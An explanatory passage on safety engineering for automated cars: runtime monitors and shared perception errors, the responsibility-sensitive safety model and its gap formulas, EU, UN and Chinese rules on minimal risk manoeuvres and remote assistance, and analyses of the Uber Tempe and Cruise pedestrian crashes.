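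The fallback controller had started in all 30 drives that still failed, 24 of which involved a failure of basic driving safety. Tsai and Hariri mainly blame the weak fallback, although the monitor detected the fault late or not at all in nine cases. Simplex theory offers a more specific explanation. The monitor checks that the car will stay within its limits for a few steps under the proposed command, but not that the fallback controller could bring it back to safety afterwards, so it can hand over control when the car is already beyond recovery.

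### When the monitor shares the mistake

A monitor is most useful when it is right in the cases where the driving software is wrong. The chance that both miss a pedestrian is:

P(both miss) = P(software misses) × P(monitor misses, given that the software missed)

Suppose the perception software misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and the monitor misses one in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian in one case in ten million. If the monitor takes its list of objects from the perception software, it misses every pedestrian the software misses, so both miss one in 10,000.

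A monitor that shares the learned driver's perception can still catch bad decisions. In Waymo's flood recall, the car detected the water but slowed instead of stopping, and a simple rule using the same detection could have stopped the car. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two reasons Waymo's cars could drive at speed through freeway construction zones. They might give too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or they might fail to recognise the zone. A monitor with the same list of objects could catch the first error but not the second.

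Waymo has not published enough to show which of these its own monitor could catch. Its 2025 account of its driving system describes a separate onboard layer that validates the learned software's trajectories with the help of readable outputs from that same software. The account does not explain how much independent information the layer has about the road, what triggers it or how often it intervenes, so outsiders cannot tell how much protection it adds.

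Engineers can make a monitor more independent by giving it its own sensor, or by having it work from raw lidar points without identifying objects. Such a monitor would brake for anything solid in the car's path, however the main software classifies it. Some dependence remains, because heavy spray can affect several sensors at once. A monitor that doesn't identify objects will also brake for more harmless ones, such as steam from a manhole or a drifting plastic bag.

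### The price of needless braking

Unnecessary hard braking can injure passengers or cause a rear-end collision. A monitor that runs ten checks a second makes 36,000 an hour, so even a very low error rate causes frequent false alarms. If one check in a million wrongly triggers the brakes, each car brakes hard for no reason about once every 28 hours of driving. In a fleet of 4,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, this would happen more than 1,400 times a day.

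Developers can reduce false alarms by requiring a hazard to persist over several checks, but the car keeps moving during those checks. In the example above, the car travels another 1.5 metres during each extra check, so the monitor must either start earlier or stop the car later.

Predicting further ahead has drawbacks as well as benefits. In Tsai and Hariri's tests, extending the monitor's prediction from one step to four raised the success rate from 52% to 72% and cut fallback activations from about 17 per drive to about five. On drives without an inserted fault, however, the share of good commands that the monitor wrongly rejected rose from 1% at one step to 8% at four and 11% at six, then fell to 2% at eight. This uneven pattern probably reflects a small number of test drives, so the figures are a poor guide to the best setting.

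### Tempe, 2018

Uber dealt with false alarms by delaying braking. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of its test cars, a modified Volvo with a safety operator at the wheel, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in a 2019 report.

The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its sensors detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it repeatedly failed to detect that she was walking into the car's lane.

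With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second so that it could verify the hazard or the operator could take over. The operator had been looking at her phone. After that second, the software calculated that even its hardest permitted braking could not prevent the crash. By design, it then sounded an alert and began only a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

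With the delay and braking from the earlier example, a monitor that acted 1.2 seconds before impact would have been too late to stop the car, which needed about 35 metres and had about 22. It could still have cut the impact speed to roughly 28 mph. To stop in time, it would have had to brake almost two seconds before impact. The sensors had been detecting Herzberg for well over three seconds by then, so a checker that tracked moving objects without classifying them might have predicted that she would cross the lane. It could have used the same sensors, because the failure was in classification and prediction.

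The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which could have served as a partly independent monitor. Uber switched it off whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars might have interfered with each other and the brake module could not prioritize between two sources of braking commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and its system avoided the collision in 17 of them. The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay.

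### An officer hidden from view, 2026

In May 2026 a Waymo robotaxi arrived at a junction where police officers were directing traffic by hand. It recognised an officer's signal to stop and did so, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. Passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer. Once they had cleared, the car moved off without a signal to go and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind an obstruction. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces what is probably Waymo's report of the same crash, which it places in Austin, Texas, at a speed of 8 mph, with no reported injuries.

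Waymo found that its software did not reliably keep following an officer's instruction while the officer was out of view. It identified no other collision with this cause. It began sending out a software update in mid-September, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, and finished on 6 November. It filed the recall on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The recall covered 4,488 vehicles.

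A collision check would probably have approved the move, because the other vehicle was hidden and the junction looked clear. A more cautious check could assume that a vehicle might come out from behind any obstruction, but it would also hold the car at many ordinary junctions with a van parked on the corner.

A monitor with a memory would have suited this case better. After a stop signal from an officer, it could hold the car in place until it detected a signal to go. That rule takes only a few lines of ordinary code, and it would have worked here even with shared perception, because the software had read the stop signal correctly. A similar rule might have helped with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped or were stopping for a bus and then proceeded while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

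The rule would need an exception for when the officer walks away without signalling or the car misses the signal, because otherwise the car would block the junction indefinitely. If the car moved off after a fixed time, it could repeat the Austin crash whenever the officer stayed hidden for longer than that. Asking remote staff would be safer, if someone is free to answer and can tell from the car's cameras whether the officer is still there.

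## Can safe driving be written as rules and proved?

A monitor that brakes for a stationary obstacle needs only facts about its own car. If the obstacle is another car, the monitor also needs a limit on what the other driver might do, because nobody can prove a car safe if other drivers might do anything. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a set of such limits and proved what follows from them. The three worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and named their model responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS).

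The goal of RSS is a car that never causes a crash and that makes up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. RSS can't guarantee that the car will never crash, because a car in the middle lane of a busy highway can't stop the cars beside it from swerving into it. The model starts from five familiar pieces of advice: don't run into the car ahead, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where the view is blocked, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

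### The gap to the car ahead

The first rule becomes a formula for the smallest safe gap between two cars travelling in the same direction:

d<sub>min</sub> = max{0, v<sub>r</sub>ρ + ½aρ² + (v<sub>r</sub> + aρ)²/(2b<sub>r</sub>) − v<sub>f</sub>²/(2b<sub>f</sub>)}

- v<sub>r</sub> and v<sub>f</sub> are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
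- b<sub>r</sub> is the least braking the rear car will then apply.
- b<sub>f</sub> is the hardest braking the front car might apply.

In the worst case, the rear car is speeding up when the front car brakes. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance, because the front car also moves forward while it stops.

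Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h). The rear car responds in 0.5 seconds, might accelerate at 2 m/s² and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car might brake at 8 m/s²:

12.5 + 0.25 + 26²/8 − 25²/16 = 12.5 + 0.25 + 84.5 − 39.1 ≈ 58 m

Other assumptions give very different gaps at the same speed:

| Rear car's braking (m/s²) | Front car's braking (m/s²) | Response time (s) | Safe gap (m) |
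|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 58 |
| 6 | 8 | 0.5 | 30 |
| 6 | 8 | 1.0 | 48 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.5 | 38 |
| 6 | No limit | 0.5 | 69 |

The last row is for a front car that can stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that assumption because it would make normal traffic impossible.

### Why a car that obeys the rule stays safe

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than d<sub>min</sub>, and the rear car must then make a "proper response". During the response time, it may accelerate at no more than a. After that, it must brake at a rate of at least b<sub>r</sub> until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stopped car must not set off while the gap is too small.

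The proof goes through the drive one dangerous episode at a time:

1. The rear car sets off with a safe gap.
2. A crash can only happen after the gap has become unsafe, so consider the moment when that first happens.
3. The formula gives the rear car just enough room at that moment to complete the proper response without a collision.
4. The episode ends when the gap is safe again. If the rear car has had to stop, it waits until the gap is safe before it sets off.
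5. The next episode therefore also starts from a safe gap, and the same reasoning applies.

So the rear car never hits the front car, provided that the front car never brakes harder than b<sub>f</sub> or rolls backwards.

The lateral rule is similar. Two cars are far enough apart sideways if both could accelerate towards each other for the response time, then brake sideways, and still leave a small margin between them. A situation is dangerous only when the gap along the road and the gap across it are both too small. The proper response depends on which gap became unsafe last. Cars travelling side by side must stop drifting together, and when one car is following another, the car behind must brake.

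These checks take little computation. The car works out the limit that each nearby road user imposes and obeys the strictest, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of road users. This is possible because the rules never conflict. If they also required a car to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, the car might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) found a case that the original formula misses. The formula compares where the two cars stop, which is enough only if the rear car brakes less sharply than the front one. Suppose the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4, with the other values as before. The formula then gives a safe gap of zero, because the rear car would stop well short of where the front car stops. But the rear car closes in by about 1.9 metres before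 its stronger braking takes effect, so with a smaller gap the cars would collide before stopping. Koopman and colleagues added a term for such cases. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a proof, to show that the rule along the road prevents collisions. It then extended the proof to code that runs in simulation.

### Who chooses the numbers

Engineers can check the proof, but somebody has to choose the values of ρ, a, b<sub>r</sub> and b<sub>f</sub>. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set them because the values determine what every driver may assume about the others.

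In 2022 IEEE, an international association of engineers, published a standard on such assumptions, IEEE 2846. It covers common situations such as following another vehicle, driving alongside one or crossing a junction with a blocked view. For each, it lists the quantities that a safety model must limit. For example, a model for following must include a maximum braking rate for the vehicle ahead. The IEEE working group's slides on the final draft show these limits as symbols without values, and according to the slides, the standard does not set pass or fail criteria. According to *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024), the standard leaves further refinement to regulators or manufacturers. IEEE 2846 therefore specifies which assumptions a developer has to state, but two developers could follow it and build vehicles that keep very different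 following distances.

The working group's review of research on pedestrians shows how hard it can be to choose what walking or running speed a car should allow for. People on crossings averaged between 1.5 and 1.9 m/s, but the highest recorded speed for a jaywalker was 4.6 m/s in one source and 12.4 m/s in others, about the top speed of a champion sprinter. A car that allowed for 12.4 m/s would have to treat anyone within 12 metres of its lane as able to reach the lane within a second.

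Developers can also take values from recorded traffic. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) did this for the quantities in IEEE 2846. But *VLM-CASE* (2026) cites studies in which values matched to average human driving could be too risky in bad conditions and too cautious in good ones. IEEE has since published IEEE 3321, a recommended practice for finding and validating values for a particular situation.

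A few of these numbers are now set in law. The working group's slides cite a German rule that lets an automated car assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s², this assumption raises the gap in the example from 30 to 38 metres.

Weather changes the required gap far more. Koopman and colleagues calculated it at 25 m/s for many combinations of braking rates and got results from 1.4 metres, for a car with excellent grip behind one with poor grip, to 727 metres, for a car on ice behind one that might stop dead. No single value would be both safe on ice and tolerable on a dry road. They suggest dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into many small domains, such as "flat, dry highway" or "hill with ice patches", each with its own limits and its own proof. This makes the approach more practical, but it moves the uncertainty from the formula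 to the car, which has to recognise the road surface to judge which domain it is in and can get this wrong.

### A braking rule in EU law

The European Commission's 2022 regulation contains a rule of this kind for vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians that move into the car's lane. The test uses the time to collision, meaning the time until impact if neither party changes speed. The car must avoid a crash if, when the other road user is more than 30 centimetres into the lane, the time to collision is at least:

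v<sub>rel</sub>/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v<sub>rel</sub> is how much faster the car is travelling than the other road user, β is its maximum braking, ρ is the delay before braking starts and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full force. The first term is the distance needed to lose the extra speed, v<sub>rel</sub>²/(2β), divided by v<sub>rel</sub>. The last term is τ/2 because braking force that builds up steadily has about half the effect of full braking during that time.

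For a car whose passengers wear seat belts, β is 6 m/s², ρ is 0.1 seconds and τ is 0.3 seconds. At a speed difference of 10 km/h, the threshold is 0.23 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.48 seconds, or about 1.3 metres. At a difference of 60 km/h, it is 1.64 seconds, or 27 metres. If passengers are standing, the regulation assumes much gentler braking when a vehicle cuts in, and the threshold at 60 km/h rises to 3.63 seconds. The duty applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in.

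The regulation requires cars to meet these thresholds in all environmental conditions. On a wet road where a car can brake at only 4 m/s², it would need 2.33 seconds at 60 km/h, so it could not always comply by braking alone. Its maker could exclude such roads from the ODD or justify other values to the authority, which the regulation permits.

The same regulation includes a version of RSS's first rule. The car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes at full force, unless another vehicle has just cut in. The European Commission's March 2026 amendment is stricter for automated valet parking, where the car must avoid hitting anything that cuts in, crosses or lies in its path. Lawmakers can demand this because the cars travel at no more than 30 km/h in a car park.

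### Calculating everything that could happen

RSS uses formulas prepared for particular situations, whereas reachability analysis calculates the set of all states that a road user could reach within a given time. If a car ahead is travelling at 25 m/s and may brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 2 m/s², it will travel between 21 and 26 metres in one second, and between 39 and 84 metres in three. A planned path that never meets these sets is safe against every behaviour within the assumed limits. However, the sets grow quickly, so a car that plans far ahead in dense traffic may find no free path.

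Another version, *DualShield* (2026), works backwards from the crash. It treats the car and a human driver as opponents in a game in which the human always makes the most dangerous move the model allows. It calculates every starting state from which the car could not avoid a collision, so all other states are provably safe against such a driver. The method gives tighter guarantees than forward methods that ignore how drivers react to each other.

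The calculation is too slow to run on the road, so DualShield does it in advance and looks up the answers while driving. The size of the table limits this approach. With 50 values for each variable, a table for four variables has about six million entries, and one for eight variables has about 39 trillion, so such work usually treats vehicles in pairs.

*Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025) says that calculating the sets exactly is too slow for complex traffic, given how little time a car has to decide. It uses a neural network to speed up the calculations, which puts a learned component inside the safety check. The method in *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (Gould, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works during the drive without a prepared table. It calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. For example, a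 pedestrian 3.0 to 3.2 metres from the lane who approaches at up to 2 m/s will be 1.0 to 3.2 metres away after one second. The result includes every position the pedestrian could reach, and may include some they could not. The method cut safety violations in a racing simulation by more than 99% and drove a model racing car without a crash. A few violations apparently remained in the simulation, which suggests that guaranteed sets do not yet make the whole planner safe. A racetrack also has no pedestrians or junctions, so these tests did not cover them.

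### Correcting commands with a barrier

A control barrier function gives each state of the car a score h, which is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. It is related to the barrier certificate used in the Simplex architecture, but engineers use it to correct commands instead of to decide when to switch controllers. At every step the car must choose a command that satisfies:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

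The left side is the rate at which the score, h, changes, and α is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. The car may use up its margin quickly while it has plenty, but must do so more slowly as h approaches zero. If the score is the gap to the car ahead minus 20 metres, and α is 0.5 per second, the car may close in at up to 10 m/s when the gap is 40 metres and up to 2 m/s when it is 24 metres. At 20 metres, it may not close in at all.

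If the car starts in a safe state and always has a permitted command available, it stays safe. The software usually picks the permitted command closest to the learned driver's command, using a small calculation that a car's computer can repeat many times a second. It is harder to find a score for which a permitted command always exists, and engineers have to do that first. The simple score above would fail in a real car because it ignores the distance the car needs to slow down.

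Barrier functions can also make a car too cautious if they assume that everyone else will behave as badly as possible. In *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023) used driving data to learn how much each party normally does to avoid a collision. Their car then does its own share and relies on the others for the rest. This allows more natural driving, but the safety guarantee fails if another driver does less than usual.

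### Traffic law as logic

A car can avoid every collision and still break the law by driving down a closed lane. Engineers can write traffic rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold at every moment, eventually, or until something else happens. A rule on following distance might read:

G(car ahead ∧ ¬recent cut-in → gap ≥ d<sub>min</sub>)

The G means "at every moment", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and the arrow means "if … then". The exception gives the car time to restore the gap after somebody cuts in. A program called a model checker can then test whether a plan satisfies the formula in every state it might pass through. This proves that the plan obeys the rule as written, but it cannot show that the formula captures what the law means. The amount of computation depends partly on the rule, because the checker has to keep track of past events such as a recent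 cut-in, and the number of combinations of these events can grow exponentially with the length of the formula.

*SanDRA* (2025) applies this to a car in which a large language model proposes the driving actions. The system calculates which states the car can reach while carrying out an action and obeying the formal traffic rules, and removes all others. At the same time, it prepares a fail-safe path to a state the car could stay in safely forever, such as following another car under a verified cruise controller.

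The guarantee against collisions is stronger than the guarantee on following distance because it covers every movement the vehicle ahead might make. The check on the following-distance traffic rule covers only that vehicle's most likely movement. If the vehicle ahead does something less likely, the car may break the traffic rule but should still avoid a crash.

Traffic rules can also conflict, as when a car can avoid a crash only by crossing a solid line. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) cites work in which ranking rules by priority substantially reduced violations in simulation. Traffic law rarely states such a ranking, so someone has to choose it.

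### Proofs about the network itself

All these methods constrain a learned driver from outside. Proving properties of the driver's neural network is harder. Many networks consist of simple units that either pass a number on or output zero. A tool can check such a network exactly for any one pattern of active units, but 300 units allow up to 2<sup>300</sup> patterns, too many to check one by one. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks of that size, built for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, that took only five numbers as input. They also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

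Newer tools rule out most patterns by calculating with ranges of values, and they can handle much larger networks. For a camera network, they usually prove that its answer for one image stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Such a proof is useful against slight noise or tampering, but it doesn't cover images of a different pedestrian wearing a different coat and standing somewhere else.

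Even with faster tools, engineers could not prove that a network detects pedestrians, because they would still lack a complete specification of what counts as a pedestrian. They can more easily prove properties of a network that takes a few well-defined inputs, such as distances and speeds, but another component must then measure those inputs correctly.

### When perception is wrong

Every proof about traffic starts from a description of where things are. If perception does not detect a car ahead, RSS cannot guarantee that the driverless car won't hit it, as *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out. IEEE 2846 explicitly leaves out errors of perception and prediction.

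The description includes the road as well as the objects on it. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) considers a car that uses a learned model to estimate the grip of the car ahead. Suppose the car ahead can brake at 7.8 m/s², but the model's estimate implies only 4.9. If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and the other values are as before, RSS would allow a gap of 33 metres where 57 are needed, even though the arithmetic is correct.

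Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that at least two independent sensing systems should be able to detect any object. This redundancy helps much less when the same spray or glare affects both systems, just as a monitor helps much less when it fails under the same conditions as the software it checks.

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* describes another reply, which extends RSS to a set of possible descriptions of the scene. The set contains the true description with a stated level of confidence, and the car may do only what is safe under every description in the set. For example, if the vehicle ahead could be anywhere from 28 to 34 metres away, the car acts as if the distance were 28 metres. This handles imprecise measurements well but helps less with a pedestrian whom no sensor detected, because every description in the set may omit the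 pedestrian. The safety guarantee now holds only with some probability, which developers have to establish by testing.

### People hidden from view

RSS requires a car to allow for road users it can't detect, but lets it assume they will behave reasonably. At a blind junction, the car must approach slowly enough to cope with hidden traffic up to some assumed speed. When it passes a parked car, it may assume that nobody will suddenly run out from behind it. A proof that relies on this assumption gives little assurance in similar cases, such as a pedestrian stepping out from between two vans.

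Koopman and colleagues defend making some assumption of this kind, because treating every parked car as if it hid a child about to run out would bring traffic to a halt. They would vary the assumption with context, so a car could drive normally past parked cars in the middle of the night, slow down when children are nearby and crawl if a ball rolls into the street. A careful person drives this way, but the approach again depends on perception, because the car has to recognise the ball.

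EU law allows for cases where a car can't avoid a hidden pedestrian. It requires the car to anticipate hidden pedestrians, but if one crosses its path in town, the car only has to slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. A car travelling at 40 km/h could therefore meet this requirement and still hit the pedestrian at 20 km/h.

### Drivers who break the assumptions

The 30-metre gap in the earlier example assumes that the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s². If that car brakes at 10 m/s², a car following the rule exactly could still hit it at about 35 km/h. Koopman and colleagues list stranger cases, including a boulder that falls in front of the lead car and stops it abruptly.

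RSS's fifth rule covers some of these situations. When another road user fails to respond properly, the car must swerve or brake to avoid the crash if it can do so without endangering anyone else. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) also relies on this rule in its defence of RSS. But the rule applies only when an escape is possible, and the car plans its escape on the assumption that the other driver will continue as before. If the other driver corrects a swerve at the last moment, they may steer into the car's escape path.

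### Blame and harm

Under RSS, a party is responsible for a crash if it did not make the proper response. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian waiting at a red light while an approaching car has a green light and may drive at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible. Most courts might agree, but many human drivers would have saved the pedestrian's life by slowing down for someone who looked about to cross.

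The main defence of RSS is that a promise to prevent all harm would be impossible to keep, while a clear duty can be written into software and checked. The fifth rule adds a duty to help when others are at fault, but only once a situation is already dangerous, so it does not require the car to slow down early for the pedestrian at the kerb.

*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses a different test of responsibility. The test replays a simulated crash with the other vehicle's movements unchanged but replaces the automated driving system with a model of a competent driver. If the model avoids the crash, the system counts as responsible. This comes closer to what people expect of a good driver, but the verdict depends on the model. The study mainly uses a benchmark model from UN Regulation 157. In near-crashes reconstructed by Olleja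 and colleagues, that model braked earlier than the human drivers did, so a system might count as responsible for crashes that most people would also have had.

The European Commission defines unreasonable risk by comparing a car's overall risk with that of manual driving, regardless of blame. A car that keeps stopping where human drivers don't expect it, and gets hit from behind, could be blameless under RSS and still fail that comparison.

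## What happens when the car cannot continue?

When a monitor overrules the driving software, or fog puts the road ahead outside the operational design domain (ODD), the car is still moving and has to stop somewhere. Engineers call the plan for this fallback. Under the European Commission's 2022 regulation, a fully automated car goes through these steps:

1. It detects a fault, a crash or a condition outside its ODD.
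2. It works out whether it can still perform the whole driving task. If a fault makes little difference, it may continue.
3. If it can't continue, it begins a minimal risk manoeuvre and signals this to its passengers and to other road users, for example with its hazard lights.
4. It comes to rest in a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash.
5. It stays there until its own self-checks, a human operator or both confirm that the cause has gone.

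The car does none of this if it doesn't detect the problem, so the regulation also requires a way for passengers to request a stop. Passengers sometimes notice what the software has missed. Elliot Slade was riding in a Waymo in May 2026 when it drove through a construction zone. He recalled seeing signs, lights and police in the distance as the car sped up, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026).

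### Asking a person to take over

A Level 3 car first asks the person in the driver's seat to take over. Under UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds after the request before it begins a minimal risk manoeuvre. At 130 km/h it travels about 360 metres in that time, so it has to keep driving safely after detecting that it can't continue for long.

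Ten seconds is enough for most drivers to take back control, but not for all. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured how long 26 drivers in a simulator took to do so when nothing was urgent. The median was about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 seconds for drivers who had been reading, but the slowest took almost 26 seconds. A driver who has taken the wheel may still not know what is happening on the road.

In autumn 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed changes to how the UN rules on automated driving treat the handover to a human driver, according to summaries by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The car would suspend any entertainment it provides when the handover begins. It would check that the person is in a position to operate the controls and has responded appropriately, and it would accept a gaze at any of several areas relevant to driving instead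 of just one. It would then give up control gradually, and could take back more control if the person drove unsafely. If the person were not ready when the time ran out, the car would cancel the handover and stop.

A Level 3 car therefore needs to be able to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre itself, even though it has a driver. China's first mandatory standard for Level 3 and 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, requires this manoeuvre whenever the driver fails to take over. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the driver may still intervene during the manoeuvre, but can reactivate the automated driving system (ADS) only after restarting the powertrain. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

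### Choosing where to stop

The EU regulation requires the car to stop in the safest possible place, given the surrounding traffic and the road. The car should aim to slow at no more than 4.0 m/s², although it may brake harder after a severe failure. At that rate, a car travelling at 100 km/h needs about 96 metres and seven seconds to stop. Gentle braking gives the drivers behind more time to react, but the damaged car has to keep driving itself for longer.

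The Chinese standard names three stopping places for Level 4 cars, and the choice depends on how severe the failure is:

| Stopping place | What the car must still be able to do | Main remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Safe area, such as a car park | Follow a route, perhaps for several minutes | The fault gets worse on the way |
| Roadside | Change lanes and steer | Passengers get out beside moving traffic |
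| Current lane | Brake and hold its course | Another vehicle hits it from behind |

A car with one failed camera might reach a car park, while a car that has lost all its sensors may have to brake where it is. The right choice also depends on where the car is. Stopping in the lane is dangerous just past a blind bend, and on a railway crossing it could be worse than driving another 30 metres with poor sensors. The car needs a map or working perception to detect these hazards, and its perception may have failed.

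A minimal risk condition can still be risky. The UN rules use the more modest term "mitigated risk condition". In September 2026 the UK listed how to define this condition and assess its risk among the questions the UN group still has to answer. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed clarifying that a car leaving its ODD must aim for a safe stopping place whether or not its design includes a human who can take over.

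### Keeping the brakes and steering working

A system fails safe if a fault puts it into a harmless state, usually by switching it off. Cruise control can fail safe because a human is still driving. A system fails operational if it keeps working after a fault, perhaps with reduced performance. A driverless car has to fail operational for at least as long as its minimal risk manoeuvre takes, because a car that switches off its steering at 100 km/h can't reach the roadside.

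To stop safely, the car still needs a computer to choose the path, power to run it, steering and brakes. Backing up only one of these is not enough, because a backup computer is useless if it shares a dead power supply with the main one, and backup brakes can't steer the car out of a lane of moving traffic. Waymo's safety reports describe a second computer that can bring the car to a stop, along with backup steering, braking and power.

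Spares help most when they fail independently. Suppose a car has two power supplies, each of which fails on average once in 10,000 hours, and when one fails, the other must last one minute while the car pulls over. If the failures are independent, the car loses both supplies about once in three billion hours of driving. But if 1% of each supply's failures come from a shared cause that disables both, such as a wet connector, the car loses all power about once in a million hours. In a fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day, that would happen about once every 25 days.

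Where a fault affects the brakes or steering, the EU regulation requires the manoeuvre to allow for the remaining performance. If a car's backup brakes can slow it at only 2 m/s², it needs about 193 metres to stop from 100 km/h, and the system has to plan for that distance from the start of the manoeuvre.

### Help from a distance

Many operators also have staff who can help a car over a wireless link. People use the word "remote" for very different arrangements. WMG, a department of the University of Warwick, found 19 references to remote activities in the draft UN regulation but a definition only of remote termination, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). In October 2026 the UK gave the UN group a paper that sorts the terms into four categories:

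| Category | What happens | Who performs the driving task |
|---|---|---|
| Remote termination | Someone disables the automated driving features until the order is lifted | Nobody, once a driverless car has stopped |
| Remote fleet management | Staff observe the cars | The ADS |
| Remote assistance | Staff give the car information | The ADS |
| Remote driving | A person outside the car drives it | That person |

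Delay matters most in remote driving. If the video and the returning command together take a quarter of a second, a car at 40 km/h travels 2.8 metres, on top of the distance it covers while the person reacts. The car also needs an onboard fallback, because it loses its driver if the link drops. The Law Commission's *Remote Driving* (2023) advised the British government on how to regulate the practice. The commission also recommended banning remote driving from overseas (James, 2023).

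EU law doesn't allow remote staff to drive a fully automated car. They may tell it to start a minimal risk manoeuvre or, when it is stationary, confirm a manoeuvre it proposes. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, they may also ask it to drive itself to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h. The draft Chinese standard similarly barred Level 4 systems from relying on remote assistance for the driving task, according to Global China EV's *Lidar mandate in China's first L3/L4 self-driving standard for 2027 debunked*. Chongqing's local law, however, provides for a safety officer to take over a vehicle remotely, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026).

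Remote assistance tolerates more delay, since the car can still brake for a pedestrian while it waits for an answer. But the answer can be wrong. In January 2024, a Waymo in San Francisco ran a red light after a remote worker gave it an incorrect instruction, and a moped rider braked for it and fell.

The number of remote staff per car varies widely. Shanghai's rules for test and demonstration vehicles require one remote safety officer per car by default, or one for up to three cars with approval. Staff must also set out to reach a stranded driverless car within 15 minutes. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars. The jobs differ, since Waymo's staff answer requests and don't watch each car continuously, but a team that small relative to its fleet is much less able to handle a sudden rise in requests.

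A lost connection can affect many cars at once. In June 2022, nearly 60 cars from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, stopped in San Francisco after losing contact with a company server. The UK's October paper suggests developing requirements for how an ADS must perform when expected remote support doesn't arrive.

### The Cruise crash, October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A woman was crossing against the signal. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which braked but struck her at about 19 mph and stopped with her underneath.

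Cruise had designed its cars to remain stationary after some collisions and to pull out of traffic after others. The software wrongly classified this crash as a side impact, so the car began to pull over. It dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that one of the car's side cameras had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software detected her legs briefly but did not classify or track them. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without checking.

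Backup hardware would not have prevented this, because the brakes, steering and power all worked. The fallback relied on a mistaken description of the crash. A simple rule could have kept the car stopped whenever a person it had been tracking disappeared close to its front. The rule would sometimes leave a car blocking a lane unnecessarily, but that is acceptable after a possible collision with a pedestrian.

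The EU regulation might not have kept the Cruise car from moving again. After a crash, the ADS must aim to stop and to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, and it may not resume normal operation until self-checks or an operator confirm that it is safe. But pulling over could count as part of the manoeuvre, which would let the car do it before that confirmation. The draft Chinese standard required a stop after a collision, according to Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026). The Cruise car did stop at first, so the rule also has to specify when the car may move again.

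### What Cruise told regulators

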